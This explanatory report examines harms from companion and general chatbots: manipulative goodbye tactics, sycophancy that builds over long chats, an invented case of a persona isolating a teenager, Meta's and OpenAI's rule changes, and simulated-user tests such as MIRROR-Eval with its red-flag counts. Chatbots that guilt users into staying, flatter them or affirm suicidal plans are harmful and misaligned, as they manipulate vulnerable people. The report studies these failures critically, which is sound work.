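OpenAI says that its goal isn't to hold people's attention and that ChatGPT suggests a break during very long sessions. Some companion apps, by contrast, reward users for returning. Rauh and colleagues found that Replika, Linky and Paradot give users in-app currency for their first visit each day. All three also track the "level" of the relationship, and higher levels unlock features such as greater intimacy. Rewards like these can make a lonely person's evening more fun, but users get them for turning up, whether or not the chat does them any good.

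The best evidence on engagement design comes from how apps reply when a user tries to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) used GPT-4o to play a user who said goodbye after four exchanges on six popular apps. They collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app, and two researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. The share judged manipulative was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI, 13.5% on Chai and zero on Flourish, a wellness app.

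The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, the chatbot complained of neglect, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss by leaving, or described its character physically holding the user back. In a few, it ignored the goodbye.

The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for five apps. Including Flourish would lower it to 31%. The abstract also describes "real farewells", but GPT-4o wrote the chats and the goodbyes came from a prepared list. The shares also don't measure an app's general safety. Chai did better than four of the other apps, but the Belgian man who died was talking to a Chai persona.

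To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a purpose-built companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. They randomly assigned the chatbot's reply. After a plain farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When the chatbot wrote that it wanted "to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The four other tactics kept people for between 42 and 63 seconds. The claim that manipulation raises engagement "by up to 14×" refers to the number of messages, and the multiple is so large because hardly anyone writes anything after a plain farewell. The strongest tactic extended the average stay by 82 seconds.

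Curiosity explained why people stayed when the chatbot promised one more thing, and anger explained some of the extra messages they sent in response to the other tactics. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed in either case. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the continued conversations and found that three-quarters of the people repeated that they were leaving. Many were being polite to the chatbot.

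In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" line worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after 15, so it doesn't depend on a long attachment. In a third, people who read that line were no more inclined to abandon the app than people who read a neutral goodbye, so competition between apps may do little to get rid of the line.

The participants were adults who had only just started talking to the companion and said goodbye because the researchers told them to. A teenager who has talked to the same character for months might stay much longer, or might have learned to ignore the plea. The study also can't show whether anyone designed these replies. A model trained on a lot of romantic fiction could easily produce "You're leaving already?" on its own, so an investigator would need the persona's instructions and the company's training records to establish intent.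 Whether or not the replies were intended, the company could remove them and users would lose little, since a friendly goodbye is just as warm.

### Why guardrails weaken over a long conversation

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can degrade in long conversations, but it gave no figures and didn't explain the cause. The way a chatbot produces replies suggests some reasons. At the start, the model receives its instructions and a single message. Several hundred messages later, it also receives a long record of its own replies, perhaps all in the same intimate tone, and the most likely continuation is more of the same. If it has already made a concession, that concession is now part of the text it continues. A disclosure the user made early in the chat may no longer fit in the text the model receives.

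Sycophancy seems to depend on what a long conversation is about, not just on its length. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a long discussion of math, science and coding before their test messages, inappropriate agreement fell slightly. A personal conversation of the same length raised it by about two points, even when the conversation was someone else's. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* summarizes research showing that models give way more easily to an objection raised in conversation than to the same objection set beside the original answer for comparison. None of these studies measured how chatbots respond to a person in crisis, so they support OpenAI's admission only indirectly.

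In the role-play study, the first flagged exchange in a day's chat typically appeared between 13% and 46% of the way through. This delay may reflect the plot, such as a story reaching a fight scene, rather than weakening guardrails. Users wrote some of the flagged material themselves, and violence and harassment became less common over the week.

### How agreement, memory and persona combine

In this invented example, Maya, who is 15, chats with Theo, a persona whose instructions describe a devoted boyfriend.

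1. Maya writes that her friend Priya deliberately left her out of a party. The chatbot replies that this was cruel. It could have asked how she knew it was deliberate.
2. The app saves a note that Priya is cruel to Maya. Her guess is now on file as a fact.
3. A week later she asks whether to sit with Priya at lunch. The model receives the note along with the question, and the reply urges her to protect herself. It reads like the advice of someone who knows her well, but it rests on one untested complaint.
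4. She writes that Theo is the only one who understands her. The persona calls for devotion, so the reply is that he always will, and that other people don't see her the way he does.
5. Late one night she writes that nobody would notice if she disappeared. Theo replies that he would. In a love story that's a tender line, but Maya needed the chatbot to ask whether she was thinking about suicide and to direct her to someone who could help.

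Nobody at the company set out to isolate Maya, and each of these replies might pass a filter. Someone reading the log should look for the earliest point where a better reply could have changed what followed, here the question about the party. The company could also have interrupted the sequence later, by having the chatbot save a note recording only that Maya *felt* left out, or by making it drop its persona as soon as a user might be in danger.

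### From changed behavior to lasting harm

Maya's story is plausible, but no study has followed real users through such a chain and measured what each feature contributed. The experiments show that a user profile changes what chatbots write and that a chatbot's manipulative goodbye changes what people do for the next minute or so. De Freitas and colleagues list the effects on adolescents and on long-term wellbeing as open questions. The five-app walk-through didn't measure users' reactions.

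Deng and colleagues followed their 102 participants for longer, through a week of daily chats and then a week away from the platform. Participants filled in a depression questionnaire at the start, between the two weeks and at the end. Scores fell during the first week in the two groups that had started with the most distress. In one of these groups, which had ten people, scores rose again after the chats stopped. Deng and colleagues interpret this as short-term relief that can mask longer-term deterioration.

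That interpretation goes well beyond the data. A rise in scores when people stop using a chatbot could mean that it had harmed them or that it had been helping them. The study had only ten people and no comparison group that went without the chatbot. The statistics for the rise are also inconsistent. The paper reports a test statistic of 1.05 and a p-value of 0.040, which would make the rise unlikely to be chance, but a statistic of 1.05 normally corresponds to a p-value of about 0.29. If the p-value is the mistake, the rise could easily be chance.

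A company could test for lasting harm by switching off one feature for a random group of consenting adults and comparing their health with everyone else's some months later. A chatbot's memory and its tendency to agree with users often help people, so regulators should want this kind of evidence before they demand the removal of either feature. They need much less evidence to act against a chatbot that claims to be human or pleads with people who are trying to leave, because those replies deceive or pressure users regardless of their effect on health.

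## Tracing weak safety rules to company decisions

A chatbot character might flirt with a 13-year-old because managers allowed it, because nobody thought to forbid it, or because the model didn't follow an instruction. The message looks the same in each case, so an investigator needs the company's records or accounts from its staff to find out which explanation is right.

Whether a company loosened a rule, never wrote one or failed to enforce one affects both the proof and the remedy. If it loosened a rule, somebody there knew of a stricter alternative and gave it up. If it never wrote one, its staff may have overlooked the problem, or they may have proposed a rule and lost the argument. Only drafts and emails can show which happened. A company that failed to enforce a good rule will cite the rule in its defense, so the useful evidence is in test results, launch checks and user complaints.

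A reader of any internal document should ask what it permitted, when it was in force, who approved it and how the company responded. The hardest question to answer is whether anyone was harmed because of it.

### Meta's rules on romance with children

In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal published the results of months of test chats with Meta's chatbots. The newspaper found sexualized underage characters and chatbots that would engage in sexual role-play with users of any age, as summarized in Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). Meta called the tests manufactured but also restricted sexual role-play for accounts registered to minors.

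Tests like these can't show whether a company wanted the replies. For that, the Journal relied on unnamed people familiar with the decisions, who said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had pushed to loosen the guardrails, and that Meta had made an exception to its ban on explicit content for romantic role-play. Meta denied that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards.

Four months later Reuters obtained Meta's chatbot rules, a document of more than 200 pages titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Staff and contractors used it to decide which replies were acceptable when they built and trained the chatbots. The rules allowed romantic or sensual conversation with a child, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*, which carried the Reuters story. One approved example involved an eight-year-old. The Office of Senator Markey's *Letter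 to Meta on AI chatbots* points out that Meta is supposed to keep children off its platforms.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages allowing flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. The permission therefore lasted until August 2025, but Reuters did not say when it began. Meta declined to provide the revised document.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which he said prohibited sexualized role-play between adults and minors. The passages may have been a mistake. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it, though they may not have read every example in its 200 pages. But the rules also forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, so somebody had considered how far a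 chatbot could go with a child and set a limit.

Stone also acknowledged that Meta's enforcement had been inconsistent. But a chatbot that flirted with a child before August 2025 may have been following the document. In that case the rules themselves were at fault, which Stone did not concede by admitting to inconsistent enforcement.

The document doesn't show how often that happened. It also said that acceptable replies weren't necessarily "ideal or even preferable". But a contractor who marks a reply as acceptable helps train the model to treat similar replies as allowed, so a permission in a training guide can affect many conversations.

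### What Meta's executives knew

The best evidence about who made the decisions came from a lawsuit New Mexico filed against Meta in 2023, originally over the company's social media feeds and its failure to protect children from predators. In November 2025 the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, won a ruling that brought chatbot records into the case, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025). Meta had objected that producing them so close to trial was "entirely infeasible". Some of the emails and messages became public in January 2026.

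The messages deal with two separate problems. One is adults having romances with characters written as minors. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that creating such characters for adults was neither advisable nor defensible, and the global safety head, Antigone Davis, agreed that staff should push to block them. A colleague's message from February indicates that Zuckerberg also opposed them.

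The record looks worse for him on the other problem, minors having romances with chatbots. According to the February message, he wanted to block "explicit" conversations for at least younger teenagers, which leaves unclear what older ones could do and what counted as explicit. According to a summary of a February 20 meeting, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed", though the summary's remark about "racier" conversation concerned adults. In March two employees wrote that he had rejected parental controls and that staff were working on romance chatbots that under-18s would be allowed to use.

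Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents in the filing. The evidence on parental controls is an employee's account of what the managers of Meta's AI group said he had decided. Managers who want to end an argument have a reason to say that the chief executive has made the decision. The meeting summary is better evidence because someone wrote it to record what was said. An investigator would still want the original proposal, to see what "less restrictive" meant.

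Stone accused the state of cherry-picking, and said that even its selection showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots shouldn't be available to younger users. This contradicts the state less than it seems to, because a company can ban explicit chat with teenagers and still allow romantic chat, and the document Reuters obtained did allow romantic chat. The Reuters headline, "Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors", goes further than the messages support. Engadget's headline, *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*, is closer to the evidence.

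The documents do show that senior people objected. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, worried in an email that sexual interactions could become teenagers' main use of the companions, and asked whether the company wanted its products known for that. Reuters also reported that Meta had removed teenagers' access to its AI companions that January, until it could build a new version.

New Mexico won its case against Meta at trial in March 2026. The jury found 75,000 breaches of the state's consumer protection law and set the penalty at $375 million, or $5,000 per breach, according to Fortune (2026). The state's main claims were about exploitation on Meta's platforms, addictive design and misleading statements about safety, and it had sued before Meta released its companion chatbots. For these reasons, the outcome shouldn't be reported as a verdict on chatbots.

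Much of this reporting comes from one journalist, Jeff Horwitz, who wrote the Journal's story on the tests and then, at Reuters, the stories on the rules and the court filing. He and a colleague won a 2026 Pulitzer Prize for their coverage of Meta, according to The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. His stories aren't independent confirmation of one another, but Meta's admission that the rules were genuine and the emails released in court don't depend on his judgment.

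### OpenAI's rules on suicide and self-harm

Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI loosened its self-harm rules twice in the year before he died. Their claim is easier to check than most because OpenAI began publishing the Model Spec, its rules for how ChatGPT should behave, in May 2024.

| Date | What the family's lawyers emphasize | What else is relevant |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | ChatGPT had to refuse conversations about self-harm | OpenAI says that from early 2023 it trained models to respond with support |
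| May 2024 | ChatGPT "should not change or quit the conversation" | It also had to avoid encouraging self-harm, urge people to seek support and provide crisis resources |
| February 2025 | OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off a list of forbidden content | OpenAI reorganized the whole document and kept a separate instruction not to encourage self-harm |

OpenAI's 2022 guideline, which TIME quotes, was for the chatbot to give a refusal such as "I can't answer that". In May 2024 OpenAI replaced it with an instruction to stay in the conversation, which was a real change. But if OpenAI's account of its training is right, ChatGPT had begun to move away from flat refusals more than a year earlier. The lawyers' timeline, in which OpenAI reversed course five days before it launched GPT-4o, would then make the change look more sudden than it was.

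It also isn't clear that the published rules shaped GPT-4o as it was launched. In the first version of its *Model Spec* (2024), OpenAI wrote that it had "not yet used the Model Spec in its current form", although parts of the spec came from documents OpenAI had used in training, so the family needs those earlier documents. OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times before Adam's death, and the new rules could have influenced the later versions he used.

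A decent argument for the new rule is that someone who confides suicidal thoughts and gets a canned refusal may feel rejected and stop asking for help. Crisis counselors are also trained to stay on the call. But they can judge how much danger a caller is in and send help, whereas ChatGPT could only keep writing. If OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to stay in these conversations, it also needed a rule for when to bring in a human. The family's complaint is stronger about the lack of such a rule than about OpenAI's decision to loosen the existing one.

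Excerpts in press reports can make the 2024 rule look worse than it was. Futurism's report includes the instructions to encourage people to seek support and to give them crisis resources, which change the meaning of the instruction not to quit the conversation. If ChatGPT gave Adam dangerous information about methods, it broke the rules of the time, and OpenAI failed to enforce them. The instruction not to quit could explain why ChatGPT never ended a conversation, but not why it supplied that information.

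The February 2025 change is harder to interpret. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025) reports the family's claim that OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from a list in the rules two months before Adam died. OpenAI's summary, an update to *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), presented the revision as a commitment to intellectual freedom that kept guardrails against "real harm". The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* notes that the document's entire structure changed. A topic removed from one list may therefore appear elsewhere, so a reader has to search the whole document before concluding that a protection is gone.

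To prove that the revision affected Adam, his family would need to show that OpenAI retrained the model on it, and when. A jump in the weekly count of his flagged messages soon after OpenAI released a retrained model would fit their account, though he may have been getting worse anyway.

Jay Edelson, one of the family's lawyers, told TIME that OpenAI made an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement". The published rules can't prove a motive, though emails about why staff changed the wording might. The family's lawyers will have to prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them.

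The family also alleges that Sam Altman moved up the launch of GPT-4o to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible" (complaint quoted in the Los Angeles Times, 2025). OpenAI did launch the model a day before a major Google event. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that staff had squeezed some of the safety tests into about a week, and OpenAI denied cutting corners. But those tests were for catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons. More time for them might have revealed nothing about a teenager's long conversations about suicide, so OpenAI should say whether it had planned to test the model on such conversations.

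OpenAI revised its rules again in the *Model Spec* (2025) dated October 27, adding guidance on delusions and on respecting users' ties to other people. Many of the conversations in the lawsuits took place before ChatGPT had detailed written rules on either subject.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The clearest example of a company not enforcing its own rule is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025. OpenAI's Model Spec already included a rule against sycophancy, but the update made ChatGPT flatter users. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days, after users complained.

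OpenAI explained that May that it had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened other training signals that had limited sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the new model felt slightly off. But the formal tests looked good, a trial with a small number of users went well, and none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model and later said this was the wrong decision.

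The New York Times added to this account in November 2025, after interviewing current and former employees. It reported that staff responsible for ChatGPT's manner had tried the update and found it too flattering, while trials showed that users liked it and were more likely to come back. Both accounts include a warning before the release, but OpenAI emphasized a gap in its testing, while the Times described a company that let engagement outweigh its staff's judgment. The minutes of the launch decision would show what the decision-makers had been told.

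That distinction matters to the eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they allege the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and didn't adequately disclose known risks. Evidence that testers raised concerns before a release would help prove that OpenAI knew about the risks. OpenAI responded to the suits by pointing to its parental controls, break reminders and other protections for teenagers.

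OpenAI has since measured how often its models break some of these rules. *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* reports that an earlier version of GPT-5 met the company's standards in only 27% of a set of difficult mental health conversations. OpenAI chose hard cases on purpose, so ordinary users would have had better results. Still, the figure shows that a written rule may reveal little about how a chatbot behaves.

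### The plan for erotica in ChatGPT

In October 2025, less than two months after the Raines sued, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. According to TechSpot, OpenAI meant to introduce this "adult mode" in the first quarter of 2026. The change would have loosened a rule, and because the chief executive publicly backed it, the decision can be clearly traced to the company's leadership.

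People inside and outside the company objected. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT 'Adult Mode' Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that advisers had warned of a "sexy suicide coach", compulsive use and emotional dependence. It also reports a 12% error rate in the tools for detecting users' ages. If the tools mistook 12% of minors for adults, 120,000 of every million teenagers on ChatGPT could have used adult mode.

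OpenAI delayed the feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The company gave more than one reason. It told the Financial Times that it would wait for long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*. TechSpot reported that OpenAI wanted to concentrate on other products. If that was the real reason, OpenAI could revive the feature whenever its priorities change, without waiting for the research.

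The restrictions on erotica were still in place in September 2026, and OpenAI had set no release date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). The feature was never released, so it harmed nobody. But if OpenAI launched something similar and a user sued, the company could no longer argue that the risks were unforeseeable, because it had been warned about them.

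### Early warnings at Character.AI

Before founding Character.AI, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked at Google on LaMDA, a chatbot that Google declined to release to the public. Kentucky's *Complaint* (2026), which the state's attorney general filed in January, argues that they therefore knew the dangers when they opened their own chatbot to the public in September 2022.

Part of that argument has its dates in the wrong order. Kentucky's lawyers write that Google decided against releasing LaMDA after a controversy in June 2022, when an engineer claimed that it was sentient. They write that the two men then left and founded their company "despite that knowledge". But the same complaint gives 2021 as the year the company was founded. The founders could have learned from the controversy before their launch, but not before they left Google.

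Shazeer's own interviews give the complaint stronger support. In 2023 he explained that large companies had concerns about "launching products that can say anything", and that a startup could move faster. He said he wanted to build the product and "launch as fast as we can". This shows that he understood Google's caution and chose speed, but not that he foresaw the risk to a suicidal child, since a large company might mainly fear embarrassing headlines.

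Another quotation needs checking against the recording. Kentucky's lawyers quote Shazeer as calling Character.AI "really an experimental science", much like alchemy, but "Character.AI" and "is" are in square brackets, which means the lawyers supplied them. He may have been talking about language models in general, in which case the remark would not be an admission about his product.

The complaint's most specific allegations were blacked out until October 2026, when the state filed a full version. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) describes several chats from 2025, including one in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm. It isn't clear whether these chats came from ordinary users or from people testing the product. The filing alleges that at least some of the users were children but doesn't give everyone's age.

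A March 2025 email to Character.AI's help center is stronger evidence of what the company had been told. In it, a user reported that a chatbot had turned hostile and urged them to kill themselves. The email came more than a year after Sewell Setzer's death and three months after the company had introduced a separate model for teenagers with additional filters. If the report was accurate, it suggests that the safeguards still weren't working reliably. An investigator should ask who read the email, whether anyone examined the chat and what the company changed. Character.AI didn't immediately respond to Horwitz's request for comment, but it has said that it prioritizes users' safety.

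Kentucky also alleges that Character.AI lacked parental controls and effective age checks while offering characters from children's shows such as *Bluey* and *Paw Patrol*. If so, the company never built these safeguards, and there may be no old rule to compare with a new one. The useful documents would be product plans that record a proposal for an age check and a decision to postpone it.

Fewer of those documents may now come out, because the Garcia and Texas suits were dismissed "with prejudice" in October 2026, so the plaintiffs can't bring the same claims again, according to Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*. Kentucky's case and Character.AI's bankruptcy are other possible sources. In the bankruptcy, forty attorneys general warned that the company's limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney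 General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Disney, which has agreed to buy some of the assets, demanded in 2025 that Character.AI remove Disney characters, alleging that some of the chatbots were sexually exploitive.

### xAI's sexualized companion

Most of the public evidence about xAI is the product itself. In July 2025 the company added animated companions to its Grok app, including Ani, a flirtatious anime-style character. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, announced the feature himself. The app was reportedly rated for ages 12 and up, so many teenagers could use it, whoever the companions were meant for.

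In its instructions for Ani, which became public that summer, xAI told the model to play a jealous, codependent girlfriend. Instructions like these are better evidence of intent than a test chat, because somebody at the company wrote them. A sexual reply from ChatGPT might be a lapse, but xAI had asked for Ani to be possessive. The instructions don't show that xAI wanted minors to use the character. To establish that, an investigator would need to know what the company told Apple about the app's content, what age checks it considered and whether staff objected.

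### Connecting a rule to a person

Even a shocking rule may not have affected a particular victim. To connect the two, an investigator has to show that the rule applied to the product the person used, that it was in force at the time, that it permitted the kind of reply the person received, and that this reply harmed them.

| Rule or decision | Problem | Connection to a particular person |
|---|---|---|
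| Meta allowed romantic chat with children until August 2025 | Written permission; Meta says it was an error | Reuters' report on the rules identifies no child harmed through it |
| Meta reportedly had no rule against chatbots claiming to be human | Rule never written | Thongbue Wongbandue, who believed that a chatbot was a real woman |
| OpenAI told ChatGPT not to quit conversations about self-harm, from May 2024 | Rule loosened | Alleged in Adam Raine's case, not proved |
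| OpenAI released a flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 | Rule not enforced | Not Adam Raine, who had died two weeks earlier |
| OpenAI planned to allow erotica for adults | Rule nearly loosened | None, because OpenAI never released it |
| Character.AI allegedly lacked effective age checks and parental controls | Safeguards never built | Alleged in suits that ended without a ruling on the facts |
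| xAI put a sexualized companion in an app rated 12 and up | Product at odds with its age rating | The rating and the persona's instructions identify nobody |

Wongbandue's death has the clearest connection to a company's rules, even though he was an adult and the best-known passages in Meta's document were about children. A rule against claiming to be human, if enforced, would have applied to every message in which the chatbot told him it was real.

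## Testing a chatbot's safeguards with simulated users

Anyone with an account can check whether a chatbot follows its company's rules. Testers usually pose as a vulnerable user, such as a lonely 13-year-old, and record the replies, which puts no real teenager at risk. But reported failure rates range from about 10% to more than 90%, partly because chatbots differ and partly because testers set up different situations and count failures differently.

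### How to run a test

1. Choose the product that people actually use. Developers can also reach a model directly, without the persona, filters and age settings that a company adds to its app, so a test of GPT-4o by that route isn't a test of ChatGPT.
2. Define the user's age, condition and willingness to talk about it, and register the account at that age. Typing "I'm 13" into an adult account tests something else, namely whether the product notices.
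3. Fix the length of the conversation in advance.
4. Repeat each conversation, because a single chat can't distinguish a habit from a rare lapse.
5. Score the replies against a clinical rubric, a written list of harmful and helpful behaviors based on how clinicians respond to people in crisis.
6. Check the scoring. At least two clinicians should score some of the same conversations without knowing which product wrote the replies.
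7. Report the dates, the model version and the account settings.

Failure rates from one-question tests aren't comparable with those from long conversations, because a longer dialogue gives the chatbot more chances to fail. *CompanionSafe* (2026) tested ten models as companion characters. One of them, GPT-4o mini, gave unsafe replies in 17% of one-turn dialogues and 50% of seven-turn dialogues. If every reply had an independent 17% chance of being unsafe, 73% of seven-turn dialogues would contain at least one unsafe reply. The rise to 50% therefore doesn't show that the guardrails weakened during the conversation, although OpenAI has admitted that this can happen in long chats.

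Adult researchers from ParentsTogether Action (2025), an American parents' group, spent 50 hours talking to Character.AI's characters. Human testers notice problems that nobody thought to put in a scoring rubric. Common Sense Media, for example, found that Meta AI claimed to have seen teenagers "in the hallway". Simulating the user with a program is much cheaper. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) uses one chatbot to play a suicidal user and another model to judge the conversation. Software then combines the judgments into a rating, so a tester can repeat the test whenever a company updates its product.

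### MIRROR-Eval's 960 conversations

Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) followed most of these steps in a test called MIRROR-Eval, described in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*. Most of the team works for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government regulator. They tested six products through their public interfaces: Character.AI, Replika, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They tested Character.AI with three characters, called Best Friend, Therapist and Bully Cheerleader, for a total of eight configurations.

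A program built on Google's open model Gemma 3 played six invented Singaporeans: a girl of 13, a boy of 17, a man of 19, a woman of 26, a man of 42 and a widow of 68. Their histories were based partly on a psychological autopsy study of suicides in Singapore. Each character had two versions, one with suicidal thoughts but no plan and one with an explicit plan. The researchers collected ten 20-turn conversations for every combination, 960 in total, between May and July 2026.

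GPT-5.4 then labeled every reply, checking for nine harmful behaviors ("red flags") and seven protective ones. The red flags included supplying information about methods, glorifying suicide, discouraging professional care and presenting the chatbot as better than human company. The protective behaviors included crisis referral.

| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more red flags | Flags per conversation, suicidal thoughts | Flags per conversation, planning | Flags for method information per conversation, planning |
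|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, Therapist | 92.5% | 12.2 | 17.8 | 0.88 |
| Character.AI, Bully Cheerleader | 86.7% | 14.8 | 19.7 | 0.75 |
| Character.AI, Best Friend | 85.0% | 10.6 | 21.1 | 1.30 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 9.0 | 15.1 | 0.32 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 6.1 | 18.0 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | 5.5 | 3.7 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 3.3 | 1.4 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.12 |

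(The flags per conversation are sums of the paper's figures for each behavior, and they differ slightly from its headline averages.)

Liao and colleagues put the companion apps and Grok in a high-harm group, Gemini in the middle, and GPT-5.5 and Claude in a clearly safer group. Three of the four companion configurations use Character.AI, so an average for "companion apps" mostly describes one company's product. Character.AI had also stopped under-18s from chatting the previous November, so its results for the two simulated teenagers apply only to teenagers who get past the age check.

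### How the measure changes the verdict

Claude Sonnet 5 received at least one red flag in 46.7% of its conversations and five or more in 10.0%. GPT-5.5's figures were 48.3% and 16.7%. A reporter could truthfully write that Claude Sonnet 5 failed nearly half the time or one time in ten, depending on how many red flags count as a failure.

Neither threshold is obviously right. One flag might mean a single clumsy sentence in 20 replies or information about a method, which is dangerous even once. One reply can receive several flags, so five flags might come from two very bad replies rather than a sustained pattern.

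The ranking of the two safest chatbots also depends on the type of harm. Claude had fewer flags overall, but it received about seven for method information in its 60 planning conversations, while GPT-5.5 received none in its 120 conversations. In conversations about suicidal thoughts, three-quarters of GPT-5.5's flags were for presenting itself as better than human company or a replacement for it. Someone might therefore prefer GPT-5.5 if they are worried about a teenager in immediate danger, but Claude if they are worried about isolation.

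Chance could explain the gap between Claude and GPT-5.5 on the five-flag measure, which was 12 of 120 conversations for Claude and 20 of 120 for GPT-5.5. The 95% interval, the range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with a result, runs from about 6% to 17% for Claude and from about 11% to 24% for GPT-5.5. Two equally safe chatbots would show a gap this large about one time in eight. The 120 conversations are also ten repeats of 12 situations, so these intervals understate the uncertainty about how either chatbot would treat other kinds of users. The gap between Claude's 10% and the Therapist character's 92.5% is too large for these uncertainties to explain.

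Judging the chatbots by crisis referrals would lead to yet another conclusion. The general-purpose chatbots gave a referral in 97% of planning conversations, against 18% for the companion apps. About eight of the 240 general-purpose conversations lacked one. Even if all eight were Grok's, it gave a referral in at least 52 of its 60 conversations, but all 60 had five or more red flags. A company could therefore make Grok look safe by publicizing only its referrals.

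### From suicidal thoughts to a plan

A person who moves from thinking about suicide to planning it is in more immediate danger, and a clinician would respond with more urgency. GPT-5.5 did better at that point. The share of its conversations with five or more flags fell from 23% to 10%, and Gemini's fell from 43% to 28%, while Grok's rose from 65% to 100%.

The companion apps also got worse, and Replika's flags tripled. Across the companion configurations, flags for the three most dangerous behaviors (giving method information, glorifying suicide and helping with the plan) rose from about 0.5 to 4.6 per conversation, and at least one of the three behaviors appeared in 71% of their planning conversations. When the simulated widow said she was about to act, Replika replied as if wishing her a good night. In one Character.AI conversation, a content filter intervened at turn 18, after many turns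 of explicit planning, and the character returned to the subject in the next turn.

Liao and colleagues call companion-app harm "crisis-agnostic", meaning roughly that it doesn't depend on the crisis. Their numbers for Replika don't fit that description well. Another exception, in the other direction, is that the companion apps received fewer flags in the 26-year-old woman's planning conversations than in her earlier ones.

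Some of the change may come from the test itself. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may detect harm more easily when the user is explicit, and that the simulated user may behave differently once it has a plan.

### Recognizing a crisis isn't enough

The judge also recorded whether each chatbot recognized the danger. Grok fully recognized it in 85% of its conversations, yet 82.5% of them had five or more red flags. In one reply to the 13-year-old girl, Grok gave two crisis lines and affirmed her wish to disappear. Another time, it told the widow that her wish to die was honest and that it wouldn't tell her to see a doctor.

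Among the general-purpose chatbots, recognition and safety were only weakly related. The correlation between recognition and harmful replies was −0.165, where −1 would mean that better recognition always went with less harm and 0 that they were unrelated. The paper's conclusion that the two "moved together" for these chatbots is too strong.

A better detector may help if a chatbot misses the danger, but it won't help if the chatbot already detects the danger and responds with warm agreement, unless the company also changes what the chatbot does after detecting it. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports a related finding from other research, in which chatbots were good at detecting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help.

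### Who checked the scores

MIRROR-Eval's largest weakness is that no clinician scored the conversations, and its appendices include no human scores for any of the 960 transcripts. Six experts reviewed the rubric, but they only agreed or disagreed with its definitions. Of the five named, one is listed as a psychologist and three belong to a computer society's AI ethics group.

Two of the six experts rejected the wording of the definition of "substituting professional care", and the researchers then revised it. That behavior accounts for nearly half of the companion apps' increase in flags at the planning stage. The increase would still be large without it, because the three most dangerous behaviors rose by about as much.

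The judge, a GPT model, also comes from the same company as GPT-5.5, so it might score GPT-5.5's style of reply more leniently. This bias couldn't explain why Claude did better on most measures, but it could have made the difference look smaller than it was.

Clinicians did check the scoring in a similar test. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, had three clinicians rate each of 90 conversations between simulated users and GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Gemini 3. On a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, and an AI judge's agreement with their majority view was 0.81. These results are encouraging, but the clinicians all worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test.

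The average hides serious mistakes by the automated judge, which missed between 15% and 23% of the cases that clinicians rated as having high potential for harm, depending on the model used. It also sometimes gave the worst rating to replies that a clinician considered best practice. Clinicians themselves sometimes disagree about the right reply to a suicidal person, and when two of them gave different ratings, the most common split was between the best rating and the worst.

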